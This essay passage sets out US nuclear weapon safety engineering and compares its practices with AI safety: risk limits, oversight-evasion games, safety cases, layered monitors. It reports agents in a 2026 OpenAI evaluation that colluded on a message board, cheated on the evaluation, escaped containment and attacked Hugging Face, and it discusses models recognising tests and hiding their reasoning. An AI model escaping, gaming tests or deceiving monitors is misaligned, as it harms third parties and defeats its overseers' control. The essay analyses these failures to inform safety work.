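This protection had begun to weaken before sealed weapons removed it. From 1952, some bombs held the capsule on a motor-driven screw that pushed it into place during flight. An accident that ran the motor or crushed the mechanism could also insert the capsule, according to the slides for *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety* (Donnell, 2011). The Air Force then put bombers on round-the-clock ground alert with capsules already in this mechanism. It did not tell the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that designed and built the weapons. This history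 comes from *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens, 2001), an insider's account by an engineer who led much of Sandia's safety work. According to Stevens, the problem surfaced only when the capsules, which were warm to the touch, began to make the bombs unreliable.

Sealed weapons did away with separate capsules. *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme* (Wolfgang 2012) explains that capsules were hard to keep track of, exposed workers to radiation and could not be inserted into a missile warhead in flight. Sealed weapons also needed less nuclear material. But keeping the capsule separate had prevented a nuclear explosion in any accident, including those nobody had imagined. Engineers now had to replace that protection with parts that might burn, break or short-circuit.

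### One-point safety

If a fire or a hard landing sets off the explosive at only one spot, the blast squeezes the core unevenly. The amount of fission that follows depends on the design, and some early sealed weapons were not inherently safe against this kind of detonation.

The American standard limits the nuclear yield to the equivalent of four pounds (1.8 kilograms) of TNT, millions of times less than the Hiroshima bomb. In 1967 and 1968 officials disagreed about what probability of exceeding that limit was acceptable. Stevens recalls a design with about a one in 1,000 chance of exceeding it if the detonation began at one particular point. Defenders of the design argued that the chance of a detonation beginning exactly there was also low, perhaps one in 1,000, so the overall chance was one in a million.

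Under the standard that the Defense Department adopted in April 1968, if the explosive detonates starting from any one point, the chance of a nuclear yield above four pounds of TNT equivalent must not exceed one in a million. A designer therefore has to meet the limit at the weapon's worst point and cannot count on an accident striking somewhere else.

One-point safety does not stop the explosive from scattering plutonium, as it did at Palomares. It also covers only one weapon at a time. In 1960 Los Alamos found that with certain designs, a one-point detonation of one bomb could affect others carried beside it, which the laboratories called the "popcorn" problem.

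### The Walske criteria

The weapon's own firing system was the second possible cause of an accidental explosion, and here too officials first had to decide how much risk was acceptable. Weaver's *One in a Million, Given the Accident* describes an early Defense Department study that assumed the public would accept accidental nuclear explosions about as often as major natural disasters. On that basis, the study recommended limiting the risk to one in 100,000 a year for hydrogen bombs and one in 125 a year for atomic bombs.

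By the mid-1960s a typical requirement was stricter, at "one in 1,000,000". Carl Walske, who chaired the committee linking the Defense Department with the Atomic Energy Commission, noticed that this number had no unit, so it could mean the risk per weapon, per year or for the whole stockpile. If it was per weapon, a country with 10,000 weapons was accepting a one-in-100 chance of an accidental nuclear explosion, which no politician could defend.

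Walske's letter of 14 March 1968 supplied the units. Before a weapon receives its pre-arm signal, the first deliberate step towards using it, the chance that malfunctioning components cause a premature nuclear detonation must not exceed:

- 1 in $10^9$ "per bomb lifetime" in normal storage and operation
- 1 in $10^6$ "per bomb exposure or accident" in abnormal conditions

The letter uses parallel wording for missile warheads. A weapon should still work after normal conditions. In abnormal conditions, such as a fire or a crash, it must stay safe but need not work afterwards. For 10,000 weapons, the limit for normal conditions gives a national risk of about one in 100,000 over their lifetimes. Walske set his limits for each weapon and each accident, although people often summarise the standard that followed Thule as a yearly limit on the whole arsenal.

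The second limit applies to the chance of detonation once an accident has happened. Previously, some agencies had also factored in how rare accidents were. Suppose a weapon has one chance in 10,000 of ever being in a crash, and would detonate in one crash out of 100. Multiplying these gives one in a million, so the weapon passes under the older method. Under Walske's rule it fails by a factor of 10,000, because only the one in 100 counts.

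A limit on the risk per accident is a better rule for designers than a limit on total risk, because they control how a weapon responds to a crash but not how often aircraft crash. Under a limit on total risk, a weapon that passed when crashes were rare could later fail, with no change to its parts, because the Air Force kept more armed bombers in the air and more of them crashed. With a limit per accident, however, the total risk still depends on the number of accidents. If each of the 32 accidents on the Pentagon's list had involved one weapon that exactly met the limit, the chance of a nuclear explosion in at least one of them would have been about one in 30,000.

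### Why three safeguards may be worth little more than one

The obvious way to reach one in a million is to stack up ordinary safeguards, but a common-cause failure like the one at Goldsboro can spoil the calculation even if it is rare. Imagine a bomb with three switches, all of which must fail before it can detonate, and suppose each fails in one accident out of 100. If they fail independently, the chance that all three fail in the same accident is

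$$0.01 \times 0.01 \times 0.01 = 10^{-6}$$

which just meets Walske's limit. Now suppose that one accident in 1,000 is violent enough to defeat all three at once, perhaps by crushing the compartment that holds them. The total becomes

$$0.001 + 0.999 \times 10^{-6} \approx 0.001$$

or about one in 1,000. The bomb is a thousand times more dangerous than the first calculation suggested, and nearly all the danger comes from the common-cause failure. Making every switch ten times better would hardly change the result. Adding a fourth switch to the same compartment wouldn't help either, since the crash that crushes three would crush it as well.

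The numbers here are invented, but between 1969 and 1972 Sandia's engineers found out how many such common causes a real weapon contained. Earlier analysts had assumed that solder would melt in a fire and break the circuit, and that a short circuit to ground would make the weapon a dud. Plummer and Greenwood say that some of these assumptions had no technical basis. In effect, the analysts were relying on damage from the accident, such as "charred insulation or melted solder", to keep the weapon safe.

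When the engineers heated the plastics used to insulate circuit boards, the plastics charred and began to conduct electricity, so current could cross between circuits the designer had kept apart. Weaver describes a "burned board room" where Sandia displayed the results to its managers and visiting officials. Tests of the W72, a warhead that had just gone into production, showed that a heavy current in one circuit could create unintended paths to others. Sandia had production stopped after about five units, recalled those units and added fuses.

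Calculating every possible failure proved impractical. To avoid using classified drawings, Stevens's department ran its computer program on the wiring of an imaginary electric stove, with switches roughly like those in early weapons. Even the stove had too many possible failure paths for anyone to examine. Meanwhile, contractors were estimating failure probabilities of one in ten billion or less for real weapons, with no accident data to support them. Stevens told his staff to find an approach that did not depend on probabilities. He wanted them to be able to put the safety parts on a table, state what each would do in a fire, and invite sceptics to prove them wrong.

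### Isolation, incompatibility and inoperability

They developed an approach, later named Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety, that makes safety depend on a few parts whose behaviour engineers can predict. It is based on three principles.

Isolation means keeping the parts needed for a detonation away from any energy that could set it off. Designers place the detonators and the firing circuit inside a closed barrier, which keeps out stray current from a broken cable or a lightning strike. But a nuclear weapon must always work when properly ordered to and never detonate otherwise, a requirement engineers call always/never. The barrier therefore needs a gate that lets energy through when the weapon is meant to fire.

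The gate is a strong link, a rugged mechanical switch that blocks energy until it receives a deliberate signal. Incompatibility means this signal must be unlike anything an accident could produce. Many older arming switches turned when they received 28 volts of direct current, the ordinary power supply on a bomber, so a crossed wire could turn them. Donnell counts 25 older switches that operated by mistake between 1961 and 1981. A strong link responds to a coded pattern, often of 24 pulses of two kinds, which gives $2^{24}$, or about 16.8 million, possible patterns. Most strong links allow only one attempt and lock if any pulse is wrong.

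Electrical noise in a burning aircraft, however, might easily repeat one pulse over and over instead of varying at random. Engineers therefore choose irregular patterns, and the weapon does not store the pattern for the crew's signal. A modern weapon typically has two strong links of different types. One opens on a signal of human intent and the other on a signal that the weapon is following its intended flight path. At Goldsboro, the fall resembled a real attack closely enough to operate the timer and the batteries, but a fall could not supply the signal of human intent.

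Even a strong link eventually melts in a fire. Inoperability ensures that the weapon stops working before then. It relies on a weak link, a part that the weapon needs in order to fire and that is built to fail early in an accident. The weak link is often the capacitor that stores the energy for the detonators. In Donnell's example, the capacitor fails permanently at about 300°F (150°C), while the strong link holds until about 1,100°F (590°C).

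| Temperature in the fire | Weak link | Strong link | What prevents a detonation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both parts below 300°F | Works | Holds | The strong link |
| Both between 300°F and 1,100°F | Dead | Holds | Both |
| Both above 1,100°F | Dead | May fail | The weak link |
| Strong link above 1,100°F, weak link still below 300°F | Works | May fail | Nothing assured by this pair |

If both parts are at the same temperature, a dangerous combination would require a fire that was hotter than 1,100°F and cooler than 300°F at once. That is impossible, so the argument doesn't depend on how often aircraft burn, how hot the fuel gets or how long the fire lasts. In the earlier example, a severe accident was dangerous because it defeated every safeguard together. Here a severe fire also destroys the strong link, but only after it has destroyed the weapon's ability to fire.

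This reasoning fails in the case shown in the bottom row of the table, where a fire that heats one side of the weapon could destroy the strong link while the capacitor stayed cool. Plummer and Greenwood acknowledge that the first generation of strong links, developed in the early 1970s, had this weakness because the capacitor was not always close by and a local hot spot could reach the strong link first. Engineers could find this flaw by checking where the parts sat and correct it by moving them together, but they have no comparable way to find an error in an estimate of one in ten billion.

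Some safety claims still depend on multiplying probabilities. If a power line falls across a weapon without starting a fire, the weak link does not fail and disable the weapon, so safety depends on the two strong links. Designers claim that each strong link would fail in no more than one in 1,000 such accidents. The chance of both failing is then at most one in a million, but only if they fail independently. For normal conditions, designers add a third safeguard and claim one in a billion. *Modern U.S. Nuclear Weapon System Safety Design Process* (Brewer, 2018) lists ways to make independence more believable: putting the safeguards in different places, making them from different materials, having them respond to different kinds of energy and giving them to separate teams.

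### Permissive action links

A permissive action link is a coded lock that stops anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without authorisation. It grew out of safety work. Around 1960 a Sandia engineer, Don Wilkes, invented a switch that allowed arming only after it received a series of pulses. The switch was meant for demolition charges, which never fly and so give a sensor no acceleration or change in air pressure to detect.

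Harold Agnew of Los Alamos heard about the switch in a routine briefing. In December 1960 he accompanied members of Congress to Europe, where they were alarmed at how loosely the United States controlled its weapons on allied bases. Agnew realized that the same switch could keep a weapon locked until someone sent the code. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered such locks for American nuclear weapons assigned to NATO.

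Permissive action links and strong links both block the path to detonation until they receive a particular signal. Permissive action links guard against unauthorized use, so their codes must be kept secret from thieves and disobedient officers. A strong link guards against accidental detonation, so its signal must be a pattern unlike the electrical effects of a crash, but the pattern need not be secret. A secret code can't protect against a short circuit that bypasses the permissive action link.

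Another reason to keep the lock and the strong link separate, according to Stevens, is that they should open at different times. Commanders want the lock open as soon as an authorised order arrives, so that the weapon is ready. For safety, the strong link should stay closed for as long as possible, ideally until the weapon is irrevocably on its way to the target. If one switch did both jobs, a crew that unlocked a bomb on the runway would also remove its protection against a crash on take-off.

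In Europe, ageing F-4 fighters that carried the B61-5 bomb lacked the equipment to send the strong link's signal in flight. Either the loading crew had to send the signal on the ground or the strong link had to be switched out of the circuit, and the Air Force chose to switch it out. Sandia used separate hardware and separate departments for safety and for control over use.

### Assessors who do not work for the designers

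A designer who has spent years on a weapon can easily miss its faults, and a reviewer paid by the project has reasons not to delay it. Brewer describes a department at Sandia that assesses nuclear safety with its own funding and managers. Its staff can challenge any aspect of a weapon from early design to dismantlement, and they report directly to the laboratory's executives. The designers still have to show that their weapon is safe. According to Plummer and Greenwood, the assessors list where the weapon departs from the safety principles rather than passing it, and a final evaluation goes to military and Energy Department officials.

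Brewer dates this department to 1968, but Stevens, who ran the safety department that Sandia created that year, remembers a different role. His staff developed new safety ideas and advised the project teams, but it was not their job to assess or certify anyone's work. The full separation of assessors from designers therefore probably came later than the official date of 1968. That separation is also limited, because both groups work for Sandia. Outside reviews by Congress and by joint military and civilian study groups partly make up for this.

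### What supports one in a million

No test programme could confirm these numbers. About 700 tests without a failure would give only 50 percent confidence that one safeguard meets its target of one in 1,000 in one particular set of conditions. Testing the whole one-in-a-million claim to the same confidence would take about 700,000 tests, most of which would destroy the hardware. Brewer says the laboratories assert that a weapon meets the requirement but cannot prove it by testing.

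Engineers can still test many of the individual steps in the argument without a nuclear explosion. They can heat a capacitor until it fails, or feed a strong link millions of wrong signals in a simulation. They burn and crush components, use the results to correct computer models of whole weapons, and take samples from the stockpile to look for ageing. Full nuclear tests, which the United States stopped in 1992, would add little here, because whether a melted capacitor can still fire a detonator is an electrical question. They matter more for one-point safety, which depends on how the core itself behaves. For that, the laboratories now rely on earlier tests and calculation.

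This is good evidence that modern weapons are much safer than the bombs that fell at Goldsboro, but weaker evidence for the exact figure. Weaver reports that most participants at a 2012 workshop held by two American scientific organisations were not greatly concerned about the safety of existing warheads and worried more about cost, security and command. But the published explanations of the system come mainly from Sandia's engineers, and outsiders cannot see the classified analyses behind them.

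The same engineers raised some of the sharpest doubts. Stevens objected in the 1990s to a proposal to rely more heavily on calculated probabilities, because multiplying estimates tends to hide the uncertainty in each one. Weaver warns that independence becomes harder to establish as weapons become more complex, and that most engineers in the 1950s and 1960s also believed their designs were safe. If an independence argument has even a one in 1,000 chance of being wrong, and the two strong links would then fail together in one accident out of 100, that possibility alone adds a risk of one in 100,000 per accident, ten times Walske's limit.

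The requirements also had a gap. An accident might set off a weapon's explosive at several points at once without using its firing system, and neither one-point safety nor a strong link would necessarily help in that case. In the paper version of *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety*, Donnell (2011) reports that designers had to evaluate this possibility, but that nobody had yet developed a design requirement for it.

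## How far nuclear safety engineering carries over to AI

Weapon designers could at least describe that gap, because they knew what makes explosive detonate and could list the ways a crash might set it off. AI developers have no such list for a frontier model. Still, they and outside researchers have proposed or adopted counterparts to most of the nuclear practices: a limit on risk, a calculation before the test, independent barriers, parts that fail safely, and outside assessors. Each practice made weapons safer for a particular reason, and some of those reasons apply to AI much better than others.

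### A limit on risk

Walske's letter gave designers a numerical limit of one in a million per accident. AI companies mostly state their limits in words. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before the company deploys a model with "High" capability in a field such as biology or cybersecurity. Engineers who agree on all the facts about a model could still disagree about whether its safeguards meet that standard.

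Some researchers are trying to enforce a numerical limit while a system runs. The method in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) scores each possible action by its usefulness minus a penalty, and a caution setting $\lambda$ determines how heavily the penalty counts. After every action, a controller adjusts the setting:

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta(\ell_t - \alpha)$$

Here $\ell_t$ is the loss the action caused, $\alpha$ is the loss rate the user will tolerate and $\eta$ is the size of the adjustment. With a target of 1 percent, an action that causes a full loss raises $\lambda$ by $0.99\eta$, and a harmless one lowers it by $0.01\eta$. It takes 99 harmless actions to cancel one loss, so over time the losses settle at about one in 100 actions. This holds whatever situations the system encounters, provided that a cautious enough setting eventually rules out harmful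 actions. But the controller becomes more cautious only after a loss. That is tolerable if a loss means a botched refund, but useless for the kind of event Walske had in mind, where the first loss would already be a catastrophe.

OpenAI has proposed limiting AI's capability instead of its risk. Around the start of December 2026, its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, called for industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. The proposed metric is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that laboratories can't easily compare their values and that the metric misses gains from techniques such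 as step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). OpenAI also computes its own values with in-house code, so outsiders can't check them. Even with a perfect metric, these limits would serve a different purpose from Walske's. Like a cap on a bomb's yield, they would restrict how bad an accident could get without making one less likely.

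### The Compton constant

In May 2025 Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, called on companies to calculate the probability that they will lose control of a superintelligence before they build one. He named this probability the Compton constant, after Arthur Compton and the wartime worry that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. PC Gamer quotes him as saying, "It's not enough to say 'we feel good about it'." Accounts of Compton's own estimate differ. The Guardian's report, preserved in News Sniffer's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence*, gives it as slightly under one in three million. That is about a ninth of the three in a million that Pearl Buck reported, a figure that is itself doubtful.

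The proposal doesn't depend on the anecdote, and Tegmark and three students had already attempted a first step. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, note that American regulators require fewer than one death per 100,000 hours of flight and less than one case of core damage per 10,000 reactor-years, and they wanted comparable numbers for the oversight of AI. They made language models play games in pairs. One model, the "Houdini", tried to evade oversight, and the other, the "Guard", tried to stop it. From the results they gave each model a rating for each role, as chess federations rate players. If the Houdini's rating is $E_H$ and the Guard's is $E_G$, the Guard wins with probability

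$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}$$

so a Guard 400 points behind wins one game in 11. The researchers then fitted lines relating these ratings to each model's general ability, which they took from a public site where people compare models' answers. The lines gave them an estimate of how often oversight would succeed against a system 400 points ahead in general ability.

| Game | What the Houdini tries to do | Estimated success of oversight |
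|---|---|---|
| Debate | Win over a judge, who is the Guard | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Hide among five villagers while eliminating them | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Slip a hidden fault into a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Escape from a fictional AI company | 9.4% |

These estimates allow for a chain of overseers, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Every link has to hold, so the probabilities multiply, and a chain helps only where the game favours the overseer. If Guards and Houdinis of equal general ability are evenly matched, overseeing a 400-point gap directly works 9 percent of the time. Splitting it into two gaps of 200 points gives 24 percent for each link and 6 percent for both. If the game favours the Guard by 400 points at equal ability, direct oversight of the same gap works half the time and the two-link chain works 58 percent of the time.

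PC Gamer reports that Tegmark put the danger from a highly advanced AI at 90 percent, close to the failure rates in three of the four games. This estimate is very different from the atmospheric ignition calculation, which assumed the worst case that physics allows. Engels and colleagues tested models such as GPT-4o, which newer systems have long since surpassed, and extrapolated the trends. They also warn that a simulated escape differs greatly from a real one, and that the faults they hid for the test are simpler than real ones.

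Nobody knows the limits of what a superintelligence could do, so the formula has no upper bound for the worst case. Some researchers avoid this problem by assuming that a model is hostile and asking how much harm it could do with the access it has. The upper bound then depends on that access, which engineers control and can inspect. Calculating the risk in advance is therefore fairly promising for a model in a closed test environment, but nobody can currently calculate the Compton constant for a superintelligence operating freely in the economy.

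### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the practice to safety-critical industries such as nuclear power and aerospace. The burden of proof falls on whoever builds the system, as with Sandia's weapon designers. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that AI developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. Anthropic published sketches of such arguments the same year. It wanted a safety case to end, ideally, with a bound on the probability of catastrophe, but it set no threshold and thought a mathematical guarantee was probably infeasible.

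On 29 September 2026 OpenAI published a statement, "Towards safety cases for frontier AI training". OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that AI developers will struggle to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, and not the model's later use. They call for reviewing training data by hand, attacking the company's own test environments to find weaknesses, and keeping records that an agent cannot alter. They also provide for written dissents before a training run and approval by the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist.

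The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thinks implementing everything on the list would put the industry "miles ahead" of where it is now, but he doubts it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He distrusts arguments that list known risks and answer them one by one. Nuclear weapons analysts had a similar problem when they could account for each circuit in a bomb but had not tested what heat did to the plastic between the circuits.

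Altman says OpenAI now prepares explicit safety cases before reinforcement learning runs that it expects to raise a model's capabilities significantly, according to Business Today's *No amount of US pressure should justify recklessness*. Making a safety case convincing is harder than writing one. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that, as of October 2026, nobody had demonstrated a safety case based on control, meaning measures that aim to contain a model even if it is misaligned.

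Developers can now measure how often a model misbehaves in tests, how often it breaks out when they attack their own defences, and how fast an alarm sounds. They lack a theory that turns these measurements into a probability. How much heat a nuclear weapon's strong link can take depends on what it is made of, and an oven test on one part gives evidence about every part of the same design. A model's behaviour, by contrast, comes from its training, and the next model may fail in a new way. In July 2026 OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described failures that the company's existing tests had not caught in a model built for long tasks.

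Developers do know some conditions that make failures more likely. In the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face incident, the 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. Agents facing an apparently impossible task seldom gave up, and some took increasingly risky routes. Developers can respond by, for instance, giving agents an acceptable way to stop. But they know only that apparently impossible tasks raise the risk of failure, not a precise threshold for it like a material's melting point.

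Repeated testing is easier for AI than for nuclear weapons, because weapon tests tend to destroy the hardware, whereas a developer can run a model a million times and still have it. An oven test shows when a capacitor would melt in a burning aircraft, because it melts at the same temperature in both. A model, however, may recognise that it is in a test, and if it behaves well only when it recognises one, even a million clean tests put no limit on what it does elsewhere. Under OpenAI's guidelines, developers should track how often models recognise tests and set levels at which work must stop. They should also hide a model's written reasoning from the automated graders that reward it, so that training does not teach the model to conceal its intentions.

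### Barriers that share a weakness

OpenAI relies on several safeguards at once. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) lists alignment, which makes harmful actions less likely; monitoring, which detects them; and security, which limits what a system can reach. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that if one layer fails, others can prevent or limit the harm. The Joint Chiefs reasoned in much the same way about their four control mechanisms. Both approaches raise the question of what single event could defeat several layers together.

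A rise in capability could weaken several safeguards at once. A more capable model is better at finding holes in its test environment, and OpenAI has found that such models are also harder to monitor. Deception could have a similar effect, since some monitors read the model's written reasoning. If a misaligned model leaves its intentions out of that reasoning, the failure of alignment also weakens the monitoring. A third shared weakness may come from the defenders, because OpenAI expects AI models to do most of its security work soon, including defence against other models. If the attacking and defending models were trained on similar data with similar methods, they may overlook the same things.

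Sandia's engineers made it more plausible that their safeguards would fail independently by having them respond to different kinds of energy. OpenAI's monitoring has comparable layers. One checks for patterns in a model's internal activity, another examines its reasoning and tool use, and a third can review the full record of events. A model that writes misleading reasoning would not necessarily evade the first layer. But OpenAI would need to know how often the layers miss the same event before treating them as independent.

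Predictable failure is harder to reproduce in AI. The nearest practice is to stop when in doubt. OpenAI expects its staff to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false alarm. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes a further control that can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. OpenAI built this control into the system that runs the models, so each experiment doesn't need its own off switch.

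These controls act only after a person or system has noticed a problem. A weak link doesn't depend on detection, because heat intense enough to threaten the strong link has already disabled the capacitor. Nobody has found a property of AI models that would similarly ensure that anything breaking containment first removes the model's ability to do harm. Cutting the training computers off from the internet comes closest, since it works whether or not anyone has noticed a problem. OpenAI now considers this the responsible way to train frontier models.

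### A fire does not search

Suppose a developer could show that the chance of a catastrophic escape is one in a million per run, where a run is one copy of the model working on one task. Over a million independent runs, the chance of at least one escape is

$$1 - (1 - 10^{-6})^{10^6} \approx 1 - \frac{1}{e} \approx 0.63$$

or 63 percent. One in a million was a strict standard for weapons partly because accidents were rare. To keep the total risk over a million runs down to one in 1,000, the developer would need a limit of about one in a billion per run.

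Even this treats the model like a fire, which cannot learn from failed attempts. Random electrical noise has almost no chance of matching a strong link's 24-pulse pattern. But if a badly designed switch revealed which pulse was wrong and allowed unlimited attempts, anyone who kept notes would open it after at most 24 failures, because each failure would reveal one correct pulse. The same information would not make random noise any more likely to succeed. Against a system that can search, a barrier's strength depends on how many attempts it allows and how much each failure reveals, so one fixed probability cannot describe it.

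The agents in July 2026 had many attempts and pooled what they learned. According to the investigators' summary by Greenblatt (2026), the agents developed a universal way of cheating on the evaluation within four hours. About 1,200 agents in separate environments used the message board, and 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Their runs were not independent, since one agent's discovery improved all the others' chances of success.

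Strong links in nuclear weapons lock after the first wrong pulse, so the right sequence can't be found by trial and error. Mowshowitz similarly says that an AI's attempt to break out should count as a misalignment incident even if a safeguard stops it. If a developer logs a blocked attempt as a success for the safeguard and lets the run continue, the agent can try again.

AI's ability to search for weaknesses can also help defenders. OpenAI uses teams of its strongest models to look for ways out of its test environments, and it can close each hole they find. Nuclear weapon designers could not use a fire to search for weak spots in this way. Defenders still have to find every important hole, because an agent can escape through just one.

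The July agents were trying to pass a test, and getting round the barriers looked like a way to do it. They didn't need to want power or bear their developers any ill will. Some sceptics reject the whole adversarial picture because they see little evidence of such motives in AI systems. They may be right about the motives, but their objection doesn't account for the July agents.

### Goldsboro and the Hugging Face incident

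The designers of the Goldsboro bombs had assumed that only a crew would take certain steps towards detonation. OpenAI similarly assumed, when it evaluated its agents, that they could not reach the internet or one another. It used weaker safeguards than its public products have because it wanted to learn what the models could do, so it had to rely mainly on isolation to contain them. The agents left the test environment and attacked another company.

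At Goldsboro, a single event, the breakup of the aircraft, defeated several safeguards. OpenAI's separate environments similarly depended on a shared internal service, so a weakness in that service weakened the isolation of all of them. OpenAI has since removed shared services it considered potentially vulnerable.

The aircraft broke up too quickly for anyone to intervene, whereas OpenAI had weeks. According to its own timeline, agents first messaged each other in mid-May, and a team inside the company noticed both the messages and some forbidden internet access later that month. The managers who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not understand what this meant. They had the service repaired and let the evaluations resume, and by 8 July the agents were in contact again. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports several missed warnings.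 The closest nuclear parallel is the thirty-odd times that arming switches moved when they should not have.

One switch still worked at Goldsboro, but no designed barrier protected Hugging Face. The main intrusion ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face announced it on 16 July. OpenAI's security alert came on 19 July, too late for Hugging Face. It did help OpenAI, because agents were by then deep inside its own research systems. The agents took only limited private data, and OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data or its products.

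The agents' narrow aim probably limited the harm more than anything else. They already had the answers to most of their tasks, but kept attacking because they wrongly believed that the scoring program would reject answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI's version made no such check. Agents with the same access and a destructive goal could have done far more damage. On this comparison, OpenAI's safeguards were worse than the bomb's, although the worst plausible result was far less severe than a 4-megaton explosion.

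Other agents also escaped from tests in 2026. The day before OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack, it described a different model that had left its test environment and posted on the code-sharing site GitHub, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reports that Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had escaped testing and breached three companies. METR, which evaluates AI models, has documented dozens more incidents of agents misbehaving across all the major AI companies, The Decoder reports.

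OpenAI later replayed the July activity through its new monitoring system. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* says the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the breach of Hugging Face. This was a fairly easy test, because engineers who have studied an attack can be expected to detect it in a replay. In September, containment failed again when a configuration error let a model in training reach the internet. The system flagged the incident within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. This was a harder test of the monitoring, because nobody had rehearsed the event.

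### Who investigates

AI has no settled equivalent of Sandia's separately funded assessors. OpenAI's own Safety Advisory Group may review whether the company's protections are adequate, and a committee of its foundation's board provides oversight. OpenAI also brought in outsiders for the July incident. Its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that advisers including the security firm CrowdStrike validated key findings, and that METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examined the agents' behaviour.

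According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three people worked at OpenAI's offices over a total of six days. They report that, except where they note otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. But Fortune (2026) points out that OpenAI had asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. That period covers the attack on Hugging Face but leaves out the parts most relevant to OpenAI's own performance, which are the warnings in May and June and the agents' last week inside its network.

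This was still more access than outsiders usually get to a classified weapon review. METR has since urged companies to log such incidents routinely and, for the worst ones, to fully investigate what drove the agents' behaviour and how it arose in training. Ideally, independent researchers would conduct these investigations or at least review them. However, a weapon assessor can object before production begins, while METR and Redwood arrived after the attack, at the invitation of the company they were investigating.

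### Surety and wide distribution

Nuclear surety begins with custody. Armed forces guard the weapons, few people handle them, and nobody profits from distributing them more widely. Rebecca Gibbons argues in her War on the Rocks essay that AI companies cannot copy this while they depend on fast and wide distribution. She writes that if frontier models are as dangerous as some experts claim, they should have the same surety as nuclear weapons, but she doubts that this is possible. She regards the Hugging Face incident as a failure of surety. It happened before any release, while OpenAI had sole custody of the model, so wide distribution can't explain it, though it would make a similar failure harder to contain.

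Permissive Action Links, the locks on nuclear warheads, are difficult to carry over to AI models whose weights are published. Hatz mentions a proposal for "Permissive Action Links for AI". Soldiers guard a warhead, so a thief has to get past them before he can work on its lock. A developer can restrict access in a similar way if the model runs only on the developer's own computers. Once the developer publishes the weights, every user has a copy of the model and its lock, and unlimited time to remove the lock.

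Defenders of the present approach reply that AI developers, unlike bomb designers, can test their product repeatedly, repair it in days and withdraw it. When OpenAI's long-task model misbehaved in limited internal use, the company suspended access, wrote new tests based on the failures, added monitoring and restored limited access. After the July incident, it quarantined the weights of the model chiefly responsible. Replacing the unsafe bombs of the 1970s took far longer. Gibbons herself credits companies with some modest precautions, such as giving an advanced Claude model to selected users first so that they could fix security weaknesses. The defenders' argument is strong for models that a developer keeps on its own machines, but it fails for published weights, which nobody can recall, and for any harm that is complete before the developer can make a repair.

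A second reply is that many AI failures so far have been survivable and informative. Sandia had to estimate the chance of a detonation from a record that contained none, while AI developers have dozens of real escapes to study, along with the agents' written reasoning. They should therefore be able to learn faster than weapon engineers did. But they are studying current models, and each new frontier model can do things its predecessor could not. Weapon engineers could apply some of what they learned from one B-52 crash to the next because the aircraft carried the same type of bomb for years. OpenAI called the July incident a "warning shot", but its value as a warning depends on whether the next serious failure is similar enough for the same repairs to work.

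## Why organisations tolerated unsafe weapons, and what changed their incentives

A warning also helps only if the people who can act on it want to. The Goldsboro crash was a very clear warning, and by 1972 Sandia's engineers knew how to build a bomb whose safety parts would behave predictably in a similar accident. Yet the Air Force kept missiles without those parts on its alert bombers until 1990, and engineering problems explain little of that delay.

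### Who paid for a dud, and who paid for an accident

The two halves of the always/never rule conflict with each other, because a switch that blocks accidental signals may also block a real one. In the mid-1960s the Livermore laboratory tried to make a submarine warhead safer, and the Navy lost nearly all confidence that it would fire. Livermore spent four years trying to fix the mechanism, but the Navy eventually had to replace every warhead. Some early permissive action links had batteries that ran down without warning, and then nobody could unlock the weapon.

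Safety features could also make weapons heavier. A Sandia project called Crescent designed a bomb meant to survive any conceivable accident, even a fall from 40,000 feet (about 12 kilometres), without spreading plutonium. Its casing and padding made it three or four times heavier than most hydrogen bombs. A B-52 could have carried fewer of these bombs, and none were built.

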